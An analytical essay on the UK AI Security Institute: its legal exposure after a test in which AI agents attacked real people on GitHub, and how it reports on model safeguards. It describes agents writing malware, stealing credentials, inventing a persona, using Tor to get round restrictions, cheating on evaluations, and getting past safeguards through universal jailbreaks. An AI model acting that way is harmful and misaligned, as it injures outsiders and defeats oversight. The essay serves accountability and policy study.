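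So Kahn is right that AISI had reason to stop this test, although the case for halting all its hacking tests is weaker. AISI could have kept the ranges running without internet access and accepted that some agents would lack tools they needed. If a test needed a connection, AISI could have postponed it, or at least had staff check the agents regularly and told the agents to leave outsiders alone. That instruction would have added only a paragraph to the prompt, and although it would not have made an open connection safe, it would probably have helped.

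## Who answers for the incident in law and to Parliament

Kahn's fourth charge is that nobody has to answer for the incident. It draws on Ed Newton-Rex's view that the agent probably broke the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, Britain's main law against hacking.

Newton-Rex is right that a person who did what the agent did would be in serious trouble. But a conviction also requires a guilty mind, which is hard to find here because the agent is not a person and the people who ran the test apparently did not know what it was doing.

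### What the Act forbids

Each offence combines an act with a state of mind.

| Offence | The act | The state of mind | Maximum sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1, unauthorised access | Making a computer do something in order to get at a program or data | Intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| Section 2, access as a step to another crime | A section 1 offence | As for section 1, and also intends to commit or assist a more serious crime | 5 years |
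| Section 3, impairing a computer | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer, program or data or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
| Section 3ZA, serious damage | An unauthorised act that causes or seriously risks damage to, for example, human welfare or the economy | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends the damage or is reckless about it | 14 years, or life in the worst cases |
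| Section 3A, tools for hacking | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool for these offences | Intends such a use or, for a supplier, believes it likely | 2 years |

Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. It is not enough for an offence under section 1 of the Act, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about the damage, but only if they knew that what they did was unauthorised.

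### The agent's conduct

If a human hacker had carried out the myNetwork attack from London, prosecutors would have a strong case under section 1. A person commits that offence by making any computer, including their own, do something while intending to get into a program or data that they know they have no permission to access. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the attack worked, so AISI's finding that the attempts failed would be no defence.

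The hacker would probably also be guilty under section 3A, for writing the malware with intent to use it. Section 2 might apply too, because the hacker stole the developers' GitHub credentials to get malicious code into the project.

Section 3 could even cover the invented German engineer. In Zezev and Yarimaka (2002), the High Court held that when a computer records information as coming from one person but it came from another, this impairs the reliability of the data. GitHub's computers recorded an endorsement from "Lena Brandt" that came from the agent behind the pull request. But a court might hesitate to extend that reasoning to this case, because many people use GitHub under made-up names, and inventing a person is different from impersonating a real one.

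Malicious code ran in two places, and a defence lawyer could argue that Demir and GitHub had each agreed to run it. Demir ran it on purpose to see what it did, and GitHub's checking service runs on projects automatically. But Demir had not agreed to let a stranger run commands in his sandbox, and a section 1 charge could rest on the attempts alone.

The agent cannot be a defendant, because the offences apply to "a person" and English law does not treat software as one. AISI and Anthropic worked hard to find out whether the agent understood that its targets were real, but the answer would not decide whether any human is guilty. Lowenstein Sandler advises that the answer may affect how investigators judge the supervision of the test and whether the harm was foreseeable, but does not by itself settle legal intent.

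### Breaking GitHub's terms

GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. It is harder to say whether this also made their access unauthorised. Under the Act, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from anyone who does. GitHub controls access to its own computers, so a prosecutor could argue that it consents to access only by users who keep to its terms.

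The courts have partly supported this argument. In the Allison case, an employee looked at client accounts she knew she had no authority to see and passed the data to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords held that she had committed the offence, but also that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of her authority.

If the same test applied to websites, much would depend on what each term restricts. A rule against posting malware limits what people do on a site they are otherwise free to enter. Breaking it looks more like a breach of contract than unauthorised access, and Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of contract possibly the most immediate basis for legal action in cases of this kind. GitHub's suspension of an account is better evidence of unauthorised access, because it makes clear to the user that permission has ended. The same may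 be true of the restrictions that the agent used Tor to get round.

GPT-5.6 Sol reused an exposed token for an account that apparently belonged to another of AISI's agents. GitHub would therefore be the only outsider with a complaint, although reusing the token sounds like ordinary hacking.

### What the staff intended and knew

The people who started the runs could in principle face charges. They made computers do things and wanted the agents to break into a network, but that network was AISI's own simulated one, and AISI was entitled to allow the break-in.

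Section 1 does not require an intention to access any particular computer, so it would be no defence that the staff had never heard of myNetwork. A prosecutor would still have to prove that they intended some access that they knew was unauthorised. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had not anticipated agents using the internet connection against real people, and no published evidence shows that anyone there expected it.

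Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* highlights AISI's admission that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. This omission looks much more like an oversight, which is not intent, although a prosecutor might present it as permission.

In an older case, Bignell, two police officers had a computer operator look up records for their private use. The court found no section 1 offence, and the House of Lords later explained that the operator may have stayed within his authority by answering what looked like proper requests. AISI's situation is almost the reverse, because the people giving the instructions had a proper purpose and the agent went beyond it. Section 1 does not make those people guilty of actions by the agent that they neither intended nor knew about.

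Section 3 is a greater legal risk for the staff, because it also covers a person who causes someone or something else to act, and because recklessness about the damage is enough. A jury might well find it reckless that AISI gave open internet access to agents of a kind it knew would cheat, a few days after OpenAI disclosed an attack that began in a similar test.

The case would probably still fail on knowledge. Starting the runs was authorised, and the staff apparently did not know about the unauthorised acts that followed until the morning of 28 July. They then stopped every run within an hour. The lack of monitoring that Kahn complains about reflects badly on AISI's testing, but it also reduces the staff's legal risk, because they could not know what an agent was doing without watching it.

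English courts can treat someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as knowing it, but only if the person suspected it and chose not to check. No evidence of this has emerged. A message showing that somebody had seen the pull request over the weekend and let the run continue would change the analysis considerably.

Section 3A raises the question of whether the companies committed an offence by supplying AISI with models that had their cyber classifiers off. A supplier commits an offence by providing a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that suspicion is not enough, and that prosecutors should consider whether the supplier gave the tool to a closed, vetted group of security professionals or posted it openly. That advice clearly favours the companies, because they supplied the models to a government testing body.

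Two days before AISI's agents began to misbehave, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considered similar questions about the Hugging Face attack in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). Its lawyers found no apparent sign of the intent that section 1 requires. They saw a possible gap in the law, because it is unclear whether it is an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can do real harm to computers.

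They also warned that the next organisation in OpenAI's position would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. That would hurt AISI more in a civil negligence claim than in a criminal case, since foreseeing a risk is not the same as knowing that an unauthorised act is happening.

Even with enough evidence, prosecutors would have to decide whether a prosecution was in the public interest. The Crown Prosecution Service tells them to consider the damage to the victims, whether the main purpose was financial gain, and how far the offender used false identities. The first two factors favour AISI, while the third closely matches the agent's conduct but not the staff's.

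### The Crown and victims abroad

AISI is part of a government department and not a separate company, so prosecuting it would in effect mean prosecuting the Crown. British courts have long presumed that an Act does not bind the Crown unless Parliament said so or clearly implied it. The Computer Misuse Act has no section applying it to the Crown, so a case against AISI itself is very doubtful.

However, Parliament would have had less reason to write the exceptions in section 10 if it had meant to leave officials outside the Act altogether. Those exceptions protect conduct that another law authorises or requires, as well as certain searches by the police and other investigators. AISI could not easily use them, because it does not investigate crimes and no statute gives it powers to hack. Individual civil servants can also be prosecuted for their own crimes, although it is less clear how far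 the Crown's protection would cover what they did as part of their job.

It would not matter much that Demir was in Texas and that GitHub is an American company. The Act requires at least one significant link with the home country for the access and impairment offences, and the accused being there at the time is enough. Staff working in England would meet that condition wherever the victims were.

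American law might also apply. Lowenstein Sandler links the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because those agents interacted with real external systems, but it does not link the statute to AISI. That distinction seems too sharp, because malicious code from AISI's test ran in Demir's sandbox and in GitHub's containers.

A prosecutor there would also have difficulty proving intent. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubted that a criminal case over OpenAI's models would succeed. In the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he said the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur.

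### Reform, claims and investigations

Parliament may soon change the Act, though perhaps not in the direction Newton-Rex would want. In the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, the government announced that it would overhaul the law as part of a National Security Bill (Zukas, 2026, *Britain Is Finally Giving Security Researchers the Legal Cover*). Security researchers complain that the Act gives them no defence for work done in good faith. Such a defence would protect more testers from prosecution, which is the opposite of the effect that filling the gap Mishcon de Reya identified would have.

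The published text of the Act shows no amendment after February 2023. In any case, a new offence would be very unlikely to apply retroactively to the July 2026 incident.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a police investigation, a prosecution, a civil claim or a regulator's action against AISI over the incident, though an early police inquiry might not be public. According to Pinsent Masons, the institute briefed the NCSC and other authorities on the day it found the problem.

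GitHub would have the simplest civil claim, because it could argue that the agents broke its terms of service. Demir and the maintainer had no contract with anyone in the test. They could try to sue for negligence or deceit, but they would have to show a loss that a court could compensate, and a few days' trouble on GitHub might not have caused much.

Data protection law has one offence that does not require intent. Under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a person can be guilty of recklessly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. The agent did collect the maintainers' email addresses, but the case would be weak if these were openly available on GitHub. Only the Information Commissioner, or someone with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, could bring it.

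OpenAI has been treated more harshly than AISI. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over allegedly unsafe testing, including the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), he alleges that its agents escaped control more than 80 times. OpenAI's agents did far more damage than AISI's, so the difference in treatment is not in itself evidence of favouritism. But California is suing a private company, whereas a British prosecutor or regulator taking action against AISI would be acting against part of its own state.

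### Ciaran Martin on who owned the operation

Martin leaves open whether an intrusion of this kind is illegal, but argues that whoever owns an agent should answer for what it does. In July the owner was AISI, not the companies that built the models.

Martin takes the principle from Jack Watling, a military analyst at the Royal United Services Institute. A commander who bombs a building believing it is full of enemy fighters is responsible if it turns out to be full of civilians, and he would be just as responsible if he had sent in a swarm of robots. Martin adds that Western governments reasoned this way in 2017, when they blamed North Korea for the WannaCry cyber-attack and Russia for NotPetya, even though both attacks spread much further than anyone thinks the attackers intended.

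He praises AISI for accepting that the agent was its responsibility and for promising specific changes at once, where governments and companies usually "waffle on about reviewing procedures". He thinks AISI can hardly be blamed for testing the models the same way their developers do. But he calls the existing way of testing "indefensible" and reports that security veterans joked that they would be facing lawsuits or awaiting trial if they had tested as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

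Martin's principle is a good answer to any suggestion that AISI was merely where somebody else's model misbehaved, but it is less helpful on what should follow. A commander has superiors who can investigate and dismiss him, whereas AISI has so far accepted responsibility mainly by publishing reports about itself. Those reports are valuable, because outsiders would know very little about the test without them, but AISI chose what to investigate and what to disclose.

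Martin also compares an agent's owner to the parents of a badly behaved child. English law is more lenient to parents than he implies, since they usually have to pay only if they were careless themselves. That standard would suit AISI's case quite well, because the tester would be at fault for failing to review a risky internet connection as the models improved, but not for every unexpected act by an agent.

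### Ministers and Parliament

Narayan, the minister responsible for AISI, spoke in August mainly about the wider policy. He defended voluntary testing and did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek. In remarks quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, he said the priority was public safety, not "obsessing only with the mechanism". In October, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. The demand is reasonable but awkward, because his own institute had let such agents loose on GitHub.

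The most pointed official comment came from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer. In a statement on the incident that Martin reproduces, he called for strong safeguards and "real-time oversight" from the outset, and warned that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. AISI had relied on detecting problems afterwards, though Whitehouse did not accuse it of anything.

By early December there was no public sign of the parliamentary inquiry that Kahn had asked for, or of a committee hearing devoted to the incident. It did not help that AISI published its report in early August, when Parliament is normally on its summer break. Senior MPs had a chance to raise the matter on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, but a prime minister is unlikely to know who approved the settings of a particular test.

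AISI's public summary does not name that person either. Identifying them would take documents and evidence from officials, which a select committee can request. The committee could also ask what staff knew between OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and the alarm a week later. Because the criminal case depends heavily on what individuals knew, the same evidence would show whether it is as weak as it looks.

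The reorganisation of Whitehall has made it less clear which MPs should scrutinise AISI. In 2025 Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about AISI, but a different committee normally scrutinises the Cabinet Office. Beaumont and Leung have left their full-time posts at AISI since the incident. Their departures have no known connection with the test, but they make it harder to question the people who were in charge. Narayan is still the responsible minister, so he is the obvious first witness.

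## What AISI tells the public about a model's safety

Kahn thinks AISI has an even bigger problem than the July test. He writes that when a company says in a system card that it has dealt with a risk AISI found, AISI is "silent" on whether its experts know what the company did, whether that was enough, and whether the model is safe enough to release.

Some of these questions are much harder than others. AISI can describe a safeguard if it knows what the safeguard consists of, but it has to run a test to find out whether the safeguard works. No test can show whether a model is safe enough to release, because somebody also has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

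### From the handover to the system card

The company that gives AISI a model to test chooses which version to hand over. In spring 2026, for example, AISI tested "pre-release snapshots" of two Anthropic models, meaning copies saved before their release. A snapshot can differ from the finished product, so AISI's results may describe a version that customers never use.

AISI designs and runs its own tests, but sometimes uses material from the company that made the model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI used malicious requests provided by OpenAI to test the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. This is reasonable because OpenAI decides what its models should refuse, but it also means that OpenAI's idea of misuse set the limits of the test.

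AISI then tells the company privately what it found. Keeping this step private makes sense because criminals could use a working method of getting past a safeguard until someone fixes the flaw. Security researchers often handle software flaws the same way, telling the maker first and publishing later. AISI studied with the NCSC how far that practice suits AI safeguards and published the results in September 2025.

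No law requires the company to act on AISI's finding. It can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who gets access, or conclude that the risk is too small to matter. It also decides whether to send AISI the repaired version. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

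Finally, the company writes the system card. It chooses which findings to include, how to word them and how serious to call them. In a typical sentence from its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that during external testing a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment, and that "we rate the incident as low severity". The partner was probably not AISI, which reportedly did not get that model before release. But the sentence has the gap Kahn complains about, because it gives the company's view of the severity but not the view of the people who found the problem.

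AISI can also publish its own account, in its own words. Its founding document, by DSIT, provides for it to share its findings with policymakers, regulators, other countries and the public, where appropriate. However, outside evaluators do not always control what is published. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, raised one case with the prime minister on 30 November, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in a report by the evaluator METR, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster.

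### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest recent example of findings that the public could follow. AISI gave the model capture-the-flag challenges and longer simulated attacks, and found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the attacks. It wrote that the model could exploit vulnerabilities on its own, in tasks that would take human professionals days. In separate tests, run in collaboration with Anthropic, AISI examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it for that work.

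Anthropic wrote in the system card that it decided not to make the model generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities." Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. The card has separate sections on external testing and how Anthropic reached its release decision.

This mitigation was unusually easy to check, since anyone could see that the model was not on general sale. But AISI cannot take credit for it, because Anthropic gave the model's abilities as its reason and had tested those abilities itself.

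AISI published hacking results for Mythos Preview, but it could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* CEPA, a Washington think tank, later wrote that AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". The two descriptions seem incompatible. Quinn's is more plausible, because AISI's test ranges had no active defenders, so success on them is weak evidence that Mythos could break into a defended network.

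Readers would have found little reassurance in any of the descriptions. The risk in this case was that people would think the model even more dangerous than AISI had shown, whereas Kahn worries that AISI's findings make models look safer than they are.

Anthropic has since moved from withholding such models to releasing them with safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, "which allows us to make it available to all users", while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

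Kahn's question matters more under this arrangement than it did in April, because a member of the public who got past Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos. The case for general release therefore depends heavily on how well those safeguards work, and outsiders can't judge that from the release itself.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its successors

AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026. The model was the second, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. It failed to complete another, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. No model had completed Cooling Tower at that point. According to Digital Watch, AISI warned that these controlled tests of capability did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model.

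In a separate test of the safeguards, AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works across many different requests. The jailbreak produced prohibited hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI provided, including when the model was working as an agent over many turns. The six-hour attack on ChatGPT that The New York Times described in May was probably this one.

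GPT-5.5 was already on general release when AISI published its evaluation. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, noted that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, but that unlike Mythos anybody could use it. Readers also learned that AISI had got round a version of the model's protections. They most needed to know whether the same attack still worked on the version they could buy. OpenAI can offer assurances about that, but an outsider can check only by trying the attack again.

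OpenAI has described its later mitigations in some detail. For GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which look for signs of hacking in the model's internal calculations as well as in its text. It also improved its defences against universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model itself to refuse more reliably. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

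That cuts the share of requests the model failed to refuse from 41% to 8.5%. The figure covers only one layer of protection, so the classifiers may catch some of the requests the model still doesn't refuse. But a determined attacker can try many times and invent methods that are not in OpenAI's test set. AISI's red team works to find such methods.

Kahn's complaint that companies usually don't spell out their safeguards therefore doesn't fully apply to OpenAI's account of Astra, which appeared after his column. OpenAI also listed stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does internally, including its reasoning. But his complaint still applies in part, because OpenAI doesn't spell out which fixes addressed which findings. Its safety overview for Astra refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". A reader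 can't tell from that phrase how many flaws outsiders found, how many OpenAI fixed, or whether the outsiders agreed that the fixes worked.

### What the founding document allows

Kahn attributes AISI's silence to its mandate. In AISI's founding document of November 2023, DSIT wrote that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly or unexpectedly, and that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation".

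A more specific passage in the document, which Kahn does not quote, supports his case. DSIT wrote that AISI's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that AISI "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In its definitions, DSIT added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and does not set conditions for releasing a model. So Kahn is right that AISI has no mandate to say whether a model is safe enough to release, a role the government ruled out from the beginning.

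Nothing in DSIT's document prevents AISI from addressing his other questions by finding out what a company's mitigations are, testing them, and publishing what it thinks of them. DSIT listed the safety and security of AI systems among AISI's four early priorities for evaluation. Under that heading, it asked AISI to study the limits of current safeguards and research possible mitigations, using anything from attacks on a whole system to close examination of a single safeguard.

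DSIT warned that evaluations might not be able to "assure that safeguards are effective". Safeguard tests have the reverse problem to capability tests. If an attack succeeds, AISI can say with confidence that the mitigation is inadequate. If every attack fails, AISI can only describe how hard it tried, because other testers, or the same testers with more time, might still find a weakness.

The document also supports a better argument than the one Kahn makes. DSIT justified AISI partly by pointing out that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. If a company can now announce that it has fixed a problem AISI found, and the public can't find out whether AISI agrees, part of the original verification problem remains.

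AISI still describes its work in much the same terms. In its report on the July incident, it defined its role as evaluating and understanding what frontier models can do, and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". That definition covers finding risks but not confirming that anyone has dealt with them.

### How silent AISI is

The AI Security Institute's running list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, has dozens of entries for 2026 alone, so calling AISI silent overall would be strange. But what it publishes depends a great deal on which question it is answering.

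| Question | AISI's public answer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the model do? | Frequent and detailed | GPT-5.5 completed a multi-step attack simulation |
| Can an attacker get past its safeguards? | Published in some cases | A universal jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5 |
| Did the company's fix work on the released model? | No regular public statement | The "remediation" in OpenAI's overview of Astra |
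| Should the company release the model? | None | Outside AISI's mandate |

AISI informs the public best about models' capabilities. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the figures behind its warning that hacking ability was growing faster than before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend.

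AISI has also published many findings that the companies probably didn't welcome. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, reported vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system AISI had tested. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it reported cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and in September it reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders.

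In the same report, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI took this as a sign that the strongest safeguards were improving, but warned that the quality of safeguards varied between models. The summary doesn't name either model, so the comparison is little help to a hospital deciding which one to buy, though it is enough for a minister who wants to know where the technology is heading.

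Kahn also asks whether AISI's experts know what the mitigations are. In a number of cases they clearly do, because they have attacked them. In September 2025, AISI described its continuing work on model security with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its May 2026 agreement with Microsoft includes safeguard testing. AISI has also seen systems that most outsiders never see, through its work on the companies' internal monitors. But it may not know about every change a company makes after receiving one of its reports. A company could fix a flaw the night before release and tell AISI afterwards, or describe the fix only in general terms.

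AISI can publish the kind of judgement Kahn wants. On 26 October 2026 it assessed a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which are biological AI models that anyone can download and modify. The safeguard involves removing dangerous material from the data before training. AISI found the method effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning that further training could perhaps undo it. However, the assessment covered a general method, not a fix that a company had announced for a particular product.

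AISI has also been blunt about the field as a whole. In its 29 November letter to the prime minister, which Burnham read from at the Liaison Committee, it warned that AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to control them if development continues as it is, though it said it was highly uncertain. AISI is therefore willing to express a view on safety, but it doesn't apply that view to a named model and say that the company should have waited.

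Kahn's word is wrong for capabilities and too strong for safeguards, but accurate for release decisions. It is also close to accurate for what happens between a finding and a release, where his criticism is most damaging. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November, when it listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in Britain's approach.

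### The charge of safety washing

Kahn introduces his accusation of safety washing with "at worst" and does not name any system card in which a company used AISI's findings to seem safer than it was.

A company could mislead people about AISI's testing without writing anything false. Suppose AISI finds a jailbreak, the company adds a filter that blocks that exact attack, and AISI never sees the fix. The company can truthfully write that it strengthened its safeguards in response to AISI's tests. Many readers would conclude that AISI was satisfied with the new safeguards, although a slightly different attack might still work.

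The best evidence for the charge would be a retest by AISI or another outsider showing that a flaw the company described as fixed could still be exploited in the released model. The company's assurance would then be false, whatever the company had intended. Internal messages could show intent, for instance if staff discussed AISI's name as a selling point while knowing that a fix was weak. No such case against a company AISI works with has become public, but that is only mild evidence in the companies' favour because few outsiders could find one.

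Researchers could measure how much the system cards leave out. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on transparency and how far outsiders can verify them. A similar study of the passages about AISI could count how often a company names the flaw, names the fix, and reports whether AISI tested the fix. Kahn also assumes that AISI's name reassures people, which is plausible but untested. Another study could show readers a card with and without the name and ask how safe they think the model is.

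AISI's publications make the charge harder to support. A company that wanted a seal of approval would not choose a tester that announces a universal jailbreak days or weeks after the product's release. But the people who read a company's system card may not read AISI's blog, and a business customer who sees only a line about government testing may never learn what the test found.

### Fixes and verdicts

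One reply to Kahn is that the private process improves the models regardless of what the public learns about it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. When a company repairs a flaw before release, the repair protects every user, including those who have never heard of AISI.

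This is a real benefit, and Kahn gives it too little weight, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The dozens of vulnerabilities are a count of those found, whether or not they were fixed, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri take the figure from the annual report of DSIT, AISI's own department at the time. The 40-fold difference in effort suggests that safeguards have improved, but companies have their own red teams and their own reasons to stop misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is due to AISI. AISI would have a much stronger answer to Kahn if it published how many of its findings companies had fixed and how many of those fixes it had tested.

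The other reply is that a tester who also judges whether models are safe becomes a regulator, and AISI would be one without legal powers. If it declared a model unsafe, the company could release it anyway. The company would also have no formal way to appeal against a judgement that might cost it billions. AISI would have to set its own standard, because Britain has not defined how much risk from AI is acceptable, the first gap on the Commons committee's list. The committee thinks the government should make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

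A favourable verdict could do more harm than an unfavourable one. A company could put "AISI considers this model safe" in all its advertisements, and the claim would remain there after somebody found a new jailbreak. Kahn wants to stop companies from using AISI's credibility, but a favourable verdict would let them use it far more. AISI would also have a reason to defend its verdict when new evidence appeared.

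These are strong arguments against having AISI rule on releases under the present law, but much weaker ones against having it report on fixes. AISI needs no legal power or definition of acceptable risk to report that it repeated its attack on the released version and that the attack failed, or took 40 hours instead of six. If it had not tested the fix, it could say so. That would take almost no effort and would answer much of the safety-washing charge, because readers could no longer mistake AISI's silence for approval.

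Confidentiality still leaves AISI room to report on a model's safety. Financial auditors publish an opinion on a company's private accounts without publishing the accounts themselves. AISI could likewise report how well a filter withstood testing without explaining how the filter works, and withhold the details of any flaw until the company had fixed it.

AISI already has some of the tools to go further. Since 2024 it has worked on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025 it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case requires the company to explain why it thinks a model is safe enough, so an outsider can look for the weakest step. AISI could criticise a step without taking over the decision.

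Some proposals would separate the technical work from the legal power. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has recommended making AISI an independent technical body, and thinks any narrow first bill on AI safety should build up the state's capacity to regulate. Under such a division, AISI would supply the evidence and someone with a statutory duty would decide how to act on it.

Burnham moved some way towards Kahn's position on 30 November. One of the four principles he gave the Liaison Committee was independent verification, which would let experts check "whether developers are managing the risks effectively". According to Byrne's transcript, he suggested that those experts could work inside the companies. That would give them a far better view of the mitigations than a system card does. But he presented the principles as the start of a conversation, and he did not say whether the experts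 could publish their findings. If they could report only to the company and to ministers, the public would still have to rely on the company's own account.

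## How AISI gets access to models, and whether that limits what it says

Kahn suspects that AISI keeps quiet about the companies because it fears losing access to their models. AISI does depend on their cooperation, and in September 2026 it lost some of that access for several weeks. According to press reports, though, the pressure behind this came mainly from the White House.

### What voluntary access covers

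AISI tests unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements, Sandle reported for Reuters in August. It also signs memorandums of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do but normally aren't legally binding. AISI lists a recent one with Google DeepMind on research.

The companies give AISI early access to their models, sometimes with the usual filters off, as they did in July. Some have also provided test material or access to their internal monitors.

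According to eWeek, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that AISI had pre-release access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

If a company refuses, AISI can't fine it or delay the release. How much AISI loses depends on how the company releases the model.

| How the company releases the model | What AISI can do without the company's help |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can download it | Test it fully |
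| It is on general sale | Test it after release, with the filters on unless the red team gets past them |
| Only approved customers can use it | Nothing, unless it becomes one of them |
| Only the company's own staff can use it | Nothing |

In published work, AISI found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So even without anyone's cooperation, AISI could roughly estimate what the best closed models had been able to do some months before. It would learn much less about the closed models' safeguards.

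If a developer refuses to give AISI early access to a model that later goes on general sale, that mostly delays AISI's testing. Its red team can still try to get past the safeguards after release, but by then the public already has the model. The developer's cooperation matters most for restricted models, which are often the ones whose hacking abilities worry governments most.

### Kahn's argument that AISI holds back

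Kahn's argument has three steps. AISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill, public criticism puts that goodwill at risk, and so AISI avoids criticism.

The first step in Kahn's argument is correct. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who view AISI much more favourably than he does, also write that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

The second is plausible. A company annoyed by a report could send its next model a week later or answer fewer technical questions, and outsiders would probably never know. AISI also has a lot to lose, because its work centres on seeing models before release. Its website describes testing models and "collaborating with top AI companies" on safety as parts of the same job, and people generally find it harder to criticise an organisation they work with every week.

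But the companies also have reasons to keep giving AISI access. Its red team finds flaws that they would rather fix before criminals discover them. Access is voluntary, but the companies know that Parliament could make it compulsory, and a company that cut AISI off after a critical report would give ministers a strong argument for doing that. Narayan told Sandle that if regulation came to look useful, "of course, we will look at it".

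Kahn offers only an impression to support the third step, and OpenAI's dealings with AISI count against it. AISI published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models in April, July and August. OpenAI still gave AISI its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to test before its release in early September, as Jones reported. AISI then announced that Astra had attacked outsiders in simulations. Fear of losing access did not stop AISI from publishing any of these findings.

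Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, which it had never done before. The release came four weeks after AISI published its account of what Mythos 5 had done in July, and a week after Kahn's column. Later reporting pointed to the American government as the cause, though the dates alone might suggest retaliation by Anthropic, which would support Kahn's case. Anthropic's own investigation, published alongside AISI's in October, also makes retaliation seem less likely, because it judged the model's dishonesty more harshly than AISI had.

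But published criticism can't show what AISI left out. A nervous institute might report what a model can do and omit criticism of how the company handled it. AISI's mandate already keeps it from ruling on releases, so its silence on that question doesn't tell us whether it is afraid.

AISI's choice of when to name a model is slightly more revealing. It named the models in its cheating study and its incident report, but not the two whose safeguards it compared in its trends report. The New York Times also agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot that gave AISI's red team instructions for making anthrax, "for safety reasons". This is a good reason, since naming the chatbot would tell criminals which one to try, but withholding the name also protected the company from bad publicity.

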